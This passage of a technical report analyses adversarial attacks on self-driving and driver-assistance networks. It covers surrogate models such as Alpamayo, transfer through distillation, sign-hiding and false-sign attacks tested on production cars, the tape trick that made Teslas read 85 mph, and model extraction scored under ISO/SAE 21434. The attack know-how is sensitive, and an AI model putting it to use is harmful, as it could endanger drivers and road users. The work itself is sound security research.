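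Independent sensors for emergency braking were critical in these simulations. Attacks on the steering were harder to stop, although very alert drivers prevented notably more of the resulting accidents. Chen and colleagues also found that basic safety systems and human drivers may prevent more accidents than the machine-learning defence they tested. However, some cars switch off their emergency braking when openpilot is active.

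### Alpamayo, a public model for training private ones

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are less directly connected to cars on the road than openpilot's public network, which drives the car. In January 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 1, which has 10 billion parameters, and published its weights. The model takes in video and produces a planned path and a written explanation of its decision. In August NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, under a licence that lets companies modify the model and sell products based on it. It extended this licence to the earlier Alpamayo models, which it had originally released for research.

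By August the models had more than 600,000 downloads, according to NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026). The smaller ones run on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, although an attacker would need more memory to compute gradients. NVIDIA has kept the training data private, which covers about 80,000 hours of driving for the smaller models and 115,000 for the largest. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that the original training recipe for Alpamayo 1 is also unpublished. The model is hard to reproduce without the recipe, but a white-box attacker needs only the weights.

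NVIDIA describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that developers can use to train smaller models for a car's own computer. It says the published models are not meant to run in cars, though it has driven Alpamayo 1 on city streets in a test vehicle. In August it expected the first production cars with the smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, deals with reasoning models small enough to run on a car's computer.

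### What a student model inherits

The method of training a small model to imitate a large one has the name distillation. In ordinary training, a driving network learns to match what a human driver did in each recording. In distillation, the smaller network, called the student, also learns to match the teacher's output. A simple version chooses the student's weights φ to solve

$$\min_{\phi} \; \sum_{x} \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, L\big(f_\phi(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\phi(x), f_T(x)\big) \Big]$$

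Here x is a recorded scene, y is what the human driver did, f_φ is the student and f_T is the teacher. L measures the student's error against the recording, and D measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets.

The teacher's output can contain more information than the recording. A recording may show only that the driver gave way, while a teacher might assign a 70% probability to giving way, 25% to stopping and 5% to carrying on. The student then also learns that stopping was a reasonable alternative. It learns the teacher's mistakes in the same way. NVIDIA also suggests training students to match the teacher's internal features, which should make the two networks even more alike.

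This is why a public teacher could be a better surrogate than an unrelated network. But a student can match its teacher exactly on ordinary images and still respond differently to an attack. Suppose the teacher is the toy sign reader from the first section, s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 1, and the second pixel is exactly 0.1 darker than the first in every training image. A student with the formula s = −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 gives the same score as the teacher on every one of those images. Both give 0.4 for the original stop sign at (0.6, 0.5). The attack that moves the pixels to (0.5, 0.6) lowers the teacher's score to −0.6 but leaves the student's at 0.4. If the two pixels had varied independently in training, the student would have had to learn the teacher's formula, and the attack would have transferred completely.

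Real driving images fall somewhere in between. They vary widely but rarely contain the faint patterns that attacks use, so distillation does little to make the student match the teacher's response to those patterns. Large changes to shapes and colours are more likely to resemble something in the training images, so attacks that use them may transfer better.

The closest measurements come from Papernot and colleagues, who attacked networks using substitute models that were in effect students of those networks. Most of the attacks succeeded, but they were built on the student and used against the teacher, and the student's training images included some altered to change its output. The driving studies in the previous section compared separately trained models or versions of one model, not a teacher with its own student. NVIDIA's listed results for Alpamayo cover planning, reasoning and simulated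 driving, but not how well attacks transfer to students. A public teacher would probably help an attacker, but these results don't show by how much.

An attacker could also distil several small student models from Alpamayo, the public teacher, and compute one attack against all of them, in the hope that it also works on a manufacturer's student. NVIDIA publishes tools for adapting Alpamayo and offers 1,700 hours of driving data, though its licence limits how people may use the data.

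Training a surrogate from scratch now takes little compute as well. KE:SAI has released a driving model with 68 million parameters, along with its full training recipe. Training takes less than a day on one machine with eight data-centre graphics processors, and the model did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. An attacker who guesses which image encoder a car uses could adapt such a recipe to build a planner around that encoder.

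### What runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Press reports say the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs Alpamayo. Hogan writes in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that Alpamayo does the basic driving inside a layer of fixed rules called Halos. NVIDIA (2026) itself calls the CLA the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo" in its summary of a January speech by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Other pages from the two companies describe the software differently. NVIDIA's page on the car calls it DRIVE AV and doesn't mention Alpamayo. Neither does Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, a page updated in November 2026 about the system that drives the car through cities under the driver's supervision. NVIDIA's fact sheet lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as a common error. It names Mercedes-Benz as a partner for NVIDIA's DRIVE products and warns readers not to assume that DRIVE partners use Alpamayo.

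According to the fact sheet, students of Alpamayo run on the DRIVE AGX Thor computer. La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, refers to an earlier test drive in which the Mercedes system ran on DRIVE AGX Orin, the previous generation. This difference in hardware doesn't rule out a student of Alpamayo in the CLA, since a small enough model could also run on Orin.

The safest reading is that the CLA runs DRIVE AV, which may include a network trained with Alpamayo's help. Neither company says the car uses the published Alpamayo weights, and NVIDIA's description of those models as teachers suggests that it doesn't. An attacker who downloads Alpamayo should therefore expect to mount a transfer attack on the CLA, which may not work, rather than a white-box attack.

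Even the car's name doesn't identify a single network. Mercedes-Benz developed the system with NVIDIA for Western markets, but it works with Momenta in China, where the system is already on sale. La Rocco reports that Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA also adapted the software to German roads. Langness (2026) reports in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* that in the United States, the system was only starting to reach selected customers in California in mid-November.

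### One supplier, many brands

A closed network can also be closely related to networks in other cars, because many carmakers buy their vision systems from specialists such as Mobileye, which supplies competing brands. If two brands use the same network, an attacker who extracts it from one car has a white-box model of both.

One network can run in many different cars. Openpilot supports more than 300 car models, according to Chen and colleagues. An attacker would still have to adjust for differences between the cars. The Dirty Road Patch, for example, depends on the distance between the axles and on how far the wheels turn for a given movement of the steering wheel. Sato and colleagues note that anyone can look up both numbers in the car's specifications.

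Sharing a network also weakens the protection against extraction, because the attacker can choose which car to break into. Suppose ten car models use the same network and only the cheapest fails to encrypt it properly. The attacker can buy that car, or just its computer from a scrapyard, and extract the network that the other nine protect.

Two brands with the same supplier don't necessarily share a network. General Motors, Toyota, BYD and Volvo are all on NVIDIA's list of DRIVE partners, but that list covers computers and sensor designs on which a carmaker can run its own software. A weakness in a shared chip's start-up program could help an attacker get into all of their computers, but the attacker would still have to extract each company's network separately.

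The Mercedes system is a clearer case of shared software, since Hogan reports that it will come to the CLA, the electric GLC, the S-Class, the GLE and the GLS. Mercedes-Benz has also chosen a third supplier, the British company Wayve, for a new model. Using several suppliers limits the damage from any one leak, because an attacker who extracted NVIDIA's network would learn little about Momenta's or Wayve's. But the carmaker also has more networks to protect and test.

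### How far a product is from its public ancestor

A manufacturer can reply that its network is no longer the public one. It may have fine-tuned the public model, which means training it further on its own recordings, or distilled it into a smaller network with a different architecture. Both processes change the weights, so an attack computed on the public model may fail. The results in the previous section partly support this reply, since faint noise transferred poorly even between planners with the same type of encoder. But attacks transferred well between versions of TCP, which weakens the reply, at least for patches that an attacker can change as the car moves.

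The more private data changes what the network relies on, the more it strengthens the reply. NVIDIA's public recordings amount to only about 1.5% of the driving hours used to train Alpamayo 2 Super, but an attacker who has the published weights doesn't need to repeat that training, so only the data the carmaker adds afterwards matters. A few hundred hours of recordings from German junctions would probably change the network's response to a stop sign very little, while years of recordings from a whole fleet might change it considerably.

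The two systems also use different sensors. Alpamayo 1 normally uses four cameras, while the Mercedes system has ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. A camera in another position sees a patch at a different size and angle, but an attacker can design the patch to work over a range of views. Radar is a bigger obstacle to attacks that falsify the distance to the car ahead, because a printed pattern doesn't change a radar measurement. It helps much less against attacks on steering, because a car's radar doesn't normally detect painted lane lines.

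## Attacks tested on production cars

Most tests of adversarial examples on production cars have targeted traffic sign recognition, which is convenient to test because the result appears on the dashboard while a person keeps control of the car. In the tests described here, the researchers had no access to the car's network, so they designed their patterns on surrogate models. They looked for system-level success, meaning a change in what the car displays or does. A pattern can fool the network on many camera images without causing such a change.

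### Two early tests

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International's automotive security unit tried to make an unnamed production car misread speed limits. They trained surrogate models on photographs of German speed signs and kept the alterations to shades of grey, so that a driver might take them for wear or sun damage.

The team expected fewer than 5% of its signs to transfer to the car, so it filtered out the weak ones before printing. It showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. It then ran the photographs through a classifier it had not used to design the signs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. The team chose by hand which of these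 to print at full size. It would have preferred to filter with the car's own sign reader, but that worked only while the car was moving.

Morgulis and colleagues drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those signs did so on almost every lap. They counted a sign as a success if the car reported the false speed limit or if its sign reader froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car didn't react at all, although later studies of sign-hiding attacks treat that as a success. The 40% applies only to signs that had survived heavy selection, but an attacker could make the same selection because it doesn't require a car.

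McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the second test. The security company's researchers used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a Mobileye camera. They first built their own sign reader around a webcam and designed stickers that made it misread speed limits. When they put such stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Teslas displayed 85 mph.

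The researchers then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked with only one strip of black electrical tape left, about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3. An early version of Tesla's cruise control let the driver adopt the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the researchers did this, the car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked well before it got there.

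The final version of this attack needs neither a gradient nor a surrogate model. Anyone with tape could try lengthening the middle bar of a 3 to make it look more like an 8. Keeping the camera's network secret does nothing to prevent such an attack.

McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly, but McAfee described this testing as "very limited". Mobileye said that its newer versions dealt with the problem. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed signs at the time.

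### Thirty combinations on four cars

The researchers behind these early tests used few cars and chose the attacks that looked most promising. Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, with four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but say all four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognizes both.

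The researchers tested attacks that hide signs, because a sign reader that misses signs is useless to the driver. They found three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that had hidden real signs from networks other than the ones used to design them. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original authors and checked them against the published results. The rebuilt RP₂ succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, and the rebuilt FTE 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. The rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the original, at 84.5% compared with 60.5%. Faulty copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

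The researchers computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5, which finds and labels objects in a single step, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. Three attacks on two surrogates gave six altered versions of each sign. With five pairs of car and sign, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers drove each one three times.

They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car hadn't displayed the sign by the time it drove past. For speed limit signs, they judged the display as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only once they reach the sign. All four cars displayed unaltered signs correctly in every run.

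| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign for 60 seconds | Attack versions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. The two successful attacks, RP₂ computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, both worked against Car 2's stop-sign reader. The published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. RP₂ had the lowest rate, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed on all four of these cars.

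The 6.67% average understates what a determined attacker could do, because someone who owns the same model of car as the victim can try all six versions and keep any that works. Testing 14 signs three times each took Wang and colleagues a little over two hours per car. If one working version counts as a success, the attacks beat one of the five sign readers.

The test also left out false signs, normal road speeds, rain and darkness. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. Map data cannot explain the failures, since no map would list signs placed temporarily on a roof.

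### How much three runs can show

Three failures in a row don't prove that an attack never works. If an attack hides the sign with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails three times with probability (1 − p)³. The highest p that would still give three failures at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Any of the 28 failed combinations could therefore have a true success rate of up to 63% (a one-sided 95% bound). By the same calculation, the two combinations that always worked could have true rates as low as 37%.

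Wang and colleagues argue that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results never varied, but the bound above doesn't require variation. With 30 failures in 30 runs, the bound would fall to about 10%. They considered 30 runs impractical because testing would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

Pooling several combinations gives a firmer result. Car 1 displayed the stop sign in all 18 runs against the six attack versions. If the runs were independent, the six versions' average success rate is below about 15%. The same holds for the speed-limit readers in Cars 2, 3 and 4. One version might still work fairly often on one of these cars, but the six can't all be reliable.

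### How sign memory changes the odds

Most of these cars also keep signs in memory, which makes attacks that hide signs harder. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 always behaved as if the sign were still there. Car 1 never did, even after the shortest wait tested, 20 seconds.

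Suppose a car has m independent moments at which it could detect a sign and store it. Since a hiding attack has to work at all of them and a false sign at only one, the chances of system-level success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

where hⱼ is the chance that the hiding attack works at moment j, and aⱼ is the chance that the car detects the false sign then. With ten moments, h = 0.9 and a = 0.1, these formulas give the 35% and 65% of the example in the first section.

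The number of moments depends on how fast the car is going:

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

Here d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, the car has about 2.2 moments in which to store the sign at 30 mph and 13.4 at 5 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in 79% of approaches at the higher speed and 24% at the lower one. Driving slowly across a parking roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The formula probably exaggerates this effect, because a slow car sees nearly the same image from one second to the next, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next.

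Wang and colleagues then used public networks to estimate how memory affects the three published attacks. They measured how often each attack hid a stop sign in each of six distance ranges, from 0–5 metres to 25–30 metres, and combined the results for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. In the table, "full access" means the attack was computed on the network under test. The transfer figures are averages over six other networks.

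| Attack | Full access, share of images | Full access, with memory | Transfer, share of images | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with full access to the network, RP₂ and FTE drop to success rates of 6.6% or less when the car's memory of signs is taken into account. RP₂ hid the sign in practically every image taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres, where a car with memory would very probably detect and store the sign. SIB did much better with full access because it hid the sign in 56.6% of images even in its worst distance range.

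With memory included, RP₂ and FTE did worse on the networks they were designed for than on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the weights are of limited use to an attacker who aims for a high average and neglects the distances at which the attack is weakest, though it doesn't show that knowing the weights is a handicap, because the networks differ. An attacker who knew about the memory could use the weights to concentrate on those distances, but these figures don't show how well that would work.

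Memory also accounts for much of the gap between the original papers and the commercial cars. The papers generally counted individual images, while the tests on cars counted whole approaches to a sign. On the six public networks, the transferred attacks averaged 39.1% when counted by image and 12.6% with memory included. At 12.6%, about four of the 30 combinations tested on cars would have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues found two. That difference could easily be chance, so commercial sign readers may be no harder to fool than public ones.

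Memory helps attackers who use false signs. SIB's designers also published an attack that makes a stop sign appear. With memory included, it succeeded 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar networks, about five times as often as their hiding attack.

### False signs on two brands

Ma and colleagues reported the highest success rate on production cars, 97%, for false signs. They used an image generator, with YOLO v5 as the surrogate, to design 60 cm square posters that would make a car report a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning sign for children crossing. On a sunny afternoon, they drove past each arrangement ten times, with the poster either ahead of the car or off to one side, while a passenger in the back watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory.

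Memory may have helped the posters work, but they also transfer unusually well between networks. In digital tests on eight public networks, the team's false stop sign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's. SIB's sign worked 98.6% of the time on its own surrogate but no more than about 20% of the time on any of the others.

The attack may work partly because the images resemble real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's images contained a real sign. A pattern that looks enough like a sign to fool some people will probably fool many networks too, whatever their weights. The posters don't blend in especially well, since only 41% of respondents thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

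The tests on cars measured only what appeared on the displays, so Ma and colleagues used a simulator to see the effect on driving. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. None of the older false signs they tried made it stop. SIB's, for example, worked only at short range, which left the car too little time to react.

### When the car overrules its network

Outside researchers usually can't tell which part of a commercial car defeated an attack, because they can't switch the parts off one by one. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of three research systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. All three systems come from a public competition and combine a neural network with code that controls steering and speed. The researchers assumed an attacker who had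 the weights of the network that processes camera images but knew nothing about the rest of the system.

The researchers first placed a patch on the road to make the car stop. It worked on all three systems, and in all three trials with TCP. They had to adjust the patch for blur and the simulator's lighting. Neither an unadjusted patch nor a patch of random noise had any effect on TCP. They also turned off the lighting effects on the patch itself, which made the task easier than it would be outdoors.

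Steering attacks were much harder. The patch was meant to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road, and to make it go straight on at a bend. At first, every attempt failed. The patches changed the path that the network planned, but the car didn't follow it, because TCP and NEAT both have a rule that compares the planned path with the direction of the next point on the satellite navigation route. If the two directions differ too much, the car ignores the network and steers towards that point.

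To check this explanation, Wong and colleagues replaced the network's planned direction with a constant left turn, as if an attack had succeeded completely. The car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT followed the bend even without its rules, because the patch had only weakened the network's right turn and the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands still took the car round. The researchers calculated that TCP's navigation rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

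The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a navigation route shows which way the car should go, but not whether it has a good reason to stop. An attacker who only wants to block a road or cause a rear-end collision may therefore face fewer safeguards than one who wants to steer the car.

The evaluation covered only two locations in one simulated town. To the researchers' knowledge, no car on the road uses any of the three systems. *Beyond Crash* reported much more success at steering TCP in a simulator, but its attack used a screen whose pattern changed as the car moved, while these patches were fixed. Sato and colleagues also steered openpilot in a simulator, using a fixed patch designed to keep working as the car drifted.

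*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still leave a complete driving system unaffected.

### Why attacks on commercial cars fail

An attack on a commercial car may fail because a pattern designed on a surrogate model doesn't fool the car's network, or because the rest of the car corrects the network's mistake. Secrecy contributes to the first kind of failure by forcing the attacker to use a surrogate. To show that secrecy protected a particular car, researchers would have to demonstrate that the attack would have worked with access to the network's weights.

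The best evidence about transfer comes from Car 2's stop-sign reader. RP₂ worked in all three runs when computed on Faster R-CNN and in none when computed on YOLO v5. SIB had the opposite results. Each comparison changed only the surrogate, keeping the same car, sign, memory and attack method. This strongly suggests that poor transfer caused some of the failures, although there were only 12 runs.

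In the simulator tests, an attack that had failed on TCP worked once the researchers switched off TCP's rules, which shows directly that other parts of a driving system can defeat an attack. The evidence from commercial cars is less direct. Sign memory makes it harder in principle to hide a sign, but it doesn't explain which cars resisted. Car 1 resisted all six versions without a sign memory, and the only sign reader that the attacks beat has one. The attacks may not have transferred to Car 1's network, or a brief detection may have been enough to put the sign on its display.

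None of these tests isolates the effect of secrecy. All the cars had closed networks, and some attacks still succeeded, so secrecy didn't stop those, though it may have stopped others. On public networks, access to the weights raised SIB's success rate from 12.4% to 45.1% with memory included, but RP₂ and FTE showed no such benefit. If Car 1's network is like the ones on which SIB did well, secrecy may be protecting it.

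Car 2's weakness is also unexplained. Wang and colleagues suggest that commercial networks may be based on older designs because cars take a long time to develop, or that manufacturers may adjust them to avoid false alarms. A network adjusted this way would report a sign only when the evidence was strong, so signs would be easier to hide. Neither explanation depends on whether the network is secret.

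A manufacturer could measure the effect of secrecy on its own car. It would design one set of stickers using the car's actual network and another using public surrogates, then drive the same car past both. If only the first set worked, secrecy would be protecting the car. No manufacturer seems to have published such a comparison.

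## How much secrecy counts in a car's risk assessment

Carmakers must assess the risk of attacks on their cars, so they have to decide how much credit to give secrecy, even without a test of what it contributes. The leading standard for this work is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). One method it recommends awards points for the secrecy of the information an attacker needs.

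### Five factors and four ratings

The standard expresses risk as a combination of impact (the size of the harm) and attack feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack). Analysts list the attack paths, or ways an attacker could cause a particular harm, and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. The rating measures effort, not probability. *Attack Feasibility*, an August 2026 guide from the tool vendor itemis, explains that attackers don't act at random but choose the easiest path.

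In the attack-potential method, the analyst adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026) give the standard's example values in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
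| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0–13 gives a high feasibility rating, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes similar knowledge levels in EVITA, a related method. Companies might share restricted information with each other, information at the next level stays inside one company, and only a few people have access to information at the highest level. A driving network's weights could reasonably belong at the highest level, although every car sold contains a protected copy.

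An attack that is easy in every other way stays in the high band even with the full 11 points for secrecy. Secrecy changes the rating only when the other factors bring the total close enough to a boundary. Pickford, Attale and colleagues, in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, scored an attack that copies a Tesla key fob at 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 7 = 14, or medium. Without the 3 points for restricted knowledge, the total would be 11, or high. They also note that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the fob to build the malicious hardware, but not to use it. Anyone who bought the finished device would therefore face the easier attack.

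### An illustrative example

Researchers have only begun to apply this kind of assessment to driving networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites one earlier assessment that included adversarial traffic signs, and another study that rated the exposure and severity of such attacks but did not complete the full assessment. The scores below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

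Suppose a white-box attack takes an expert up to a month, with specialised equipment and easy access to the target. The transfer attack takes a proficient person up to a week with an ordinary computer and printer.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, model strictly confidential | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 26 | very low |
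| White-box, model confidential | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 | low |
| White-box, model public | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | medium |
| Transfer attack | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | high |

The eleven points for strict secrecy lower the white-box attack's feasibility rating by two levels, which could decide whether anyone tests the car against the attack. The standard's example matrix combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. A very low feasibility gives a risk of 2 if the impact is severe and 1 if it is major, the next level down. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce only risks of 3 or more. For a risk of 1, the standard allows a manufacturer to skip the requirements on product development and validation.

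### The easiest path sets the rating

When several paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests giving the threat the highest feasibility rating among them:

$$\varphi(t) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(t)} \varphi(P)$$

Here t is the threat, 𝒫(t) is the set of paths that realise it, and φ is the feasibility rating on the four-step scale. In the example, the transfer attack makes the threat's rating high. The white-box attack's rating can vary between very low and medium without changing it. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 5 whether the manufacturer keeps the model secret or publishes it.

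This holds only if both attacks can cause the same harm. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The transfer attack in the table meets the second requirement. But if it can only hide a stop sign, while a white-box attack can also steer the car into oncoming traffic, then the ease of the transfer attack has no bearing on the steering threat's rating, and secrecy may lower that rating considerably.

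Secrecy can also start to matter after a manufacturer fixes another weakness. If retraining made the network resist attack patterns transferred from other models, the white-box attack might become the easiest attack left. An analyst should then rate the threat again, because the earlier conclusion that secrecy made no difference would no longer hold.

### The chance that a transfer attack fails

The five factors leave out the chance that a pattern designed on one network won't fool another. Most of the transferred attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed, but such an attack scores only 5 points here because it is easy to attempt.

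An analyst could count failures as extra time, as Breier and Hou do for unreliable hardware attacks. If testing several patterns on a car of the victim's model took less than a week, and the car counted as specialised equipment, the total would rise from 5 to 9, which is still rated high. That rating seems fair if one of the patterns fools the car, but it would be wrong if the car resists them all, because spending more time on the same patterns wouldn't help.

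A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which car crashes. A poster that fools one passing car in a hundred has a 95% chance of fooling at least one of 300, if the results are independent. The rating describes the effort needed to put up the poster, so the analyst has to estimate the poster's success rate separately, preferably by testing it on the manufacturer's own car.

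### Scoring the extraction of a model

The example's 26 points probably count secrecy too heavily. An attacker gets the secret information by extracting the model from a car. The points for the month, the expertise and the specialised equipment already cover at least part of that work, so adding 11 points for secrecy counts some of the same difficulty twice.

Breier and Hou propose a rule that avoids this: "Obscurity is not rated as resistance". They rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information that can't be recovered from another unit of the same type. Under their rule, the white-box attack scores 15 instead of 26 if the attacker can extract the model from a scrapped car. The extra 11 points would be justified if extraction were impossible and an attacker had to rely on an insider.

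Breier and Hou would also require evidence before giving credit for a chip's resistance to attack. When a successful attack on one unit exposes something that all units share, and the impact is major or severe, they ask for test results from hardware representative of the production car, not just a description of the countermeasures. They list proprietary models among the assets to consider, and a driving network shared by a whole fleet is such an asset.

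The extraction methods covered earlier deserve very different scores. For a voltage glitch on a start-up check with no special countermeasures, Breier and Hou assign 14 points to the first attacker and 8 to a follower who uses the published procedure, assuming unlimited access to the hardware. The follower's score gives a high feasibility rating. These scores cover only the break-in. If rebuilding the network afterwards takes an expert up to a month, the whole path scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14, or medium.

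On present evidence, recovering a full driving network from a chip's emissions would take far longer. If it takes more than six months and requires an expert, specialised equipment and unlimited access, the score is 19 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 29, which means very low feasibility. The easiest attack path sets the overall rating, so shielding the chip against such measurements would not improve that rating until the manufacturer had also fixed the start-up weakness.

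### Rating the cars again after a leak

If somebody publishes a model's weights, the knowledge score falls to 0 for every car that runs the model, including cars from other brands. In the example, this lowers the white-box attack's score from 26 to 15. The score would probably fall further, because the attacker no longer needs to open a car's computer. If an expert can design the attack within a week on an ordinary computer, the score is 1 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, and the rating is high.

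The standard expects manufacturers to keep collecting information and managing vulnerabilities until support for a product ends. According to the itemis guide, feasibility ratings almost always rise over time, as new tools and published attacks reduce the effort required. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the architecture or the range of likely attackers changes, when an analyst adds a new secret or security check to the inventory, or when somebody publishes an attack on a component family used in the car. An undetected theft might not trigger any of these reviews. Valeo learned of its engineer's copying only through a slip on a video call. Until a manufacturer learns of a theft, its risk assessment will still give the model 11 points for secrecy.

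Models are also harder to replace than keys. A manufacturer can give each car its own cryptographic key, so that extracting one key compromises only one car, but giving each car its own driving network would mean training and testing a great many networks. After a leak, the manufacturer can retrain the shared network and send out new weights. It shouldn't simply restore the 11 points, though, because attacks computed on the old weights may still work on the new ones.

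### What AI tools could change

AI tools that analyse and write code could lower the scores for time and expertise. Much of the work after a break-in is rebuilding the network from compiled programs, which an AI agent can do or help a less experienced person do. Removing components from a board and recording a chip's emissions still require equipment and laboratory time, so the reduction depends on the method of extraction.

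Even a moderate time saving could change the rating sharply, because the time score jumps from 4 points for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. Suppose extraction takes an expert two months, and the analyst gives no separate credit for secrecy. With the same window and equipment as before, the score is 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 28, or very low. If an AI tool lets a proficient person finish in three weeks, the score falls to 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, or high. If the analyst instead added 11 points for secrecy, the total would fall from 39 to 23, and the rating would rise only from very low to low.

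The 2026 literature on automotive risk supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure the effect of AI. The itemis guide attributes rising feasibility to new tools and knowledge without singling out AI. Breier and Hou say analysts should judge elapsed time against the state of expert knowledge at the time of the rating, and show how quickly an attack gets easier once others can follow a published procedure. A manufacturer could measure the effect of AI directly by giving a current AI agent one of its compiled networks and recording how long the agent and an engineer take to rebuild it. The result wouldn't change the rating of the transfer attack in the example, which is already the highest.

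### Why the methods disagree

The standard recommends two other methods, and neither has a separate factor for knowledge of the item. One considers only the attacker's route to the target, rating network access high, adjacent access medium, local access low and physical access very low. The other takes its formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities:

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

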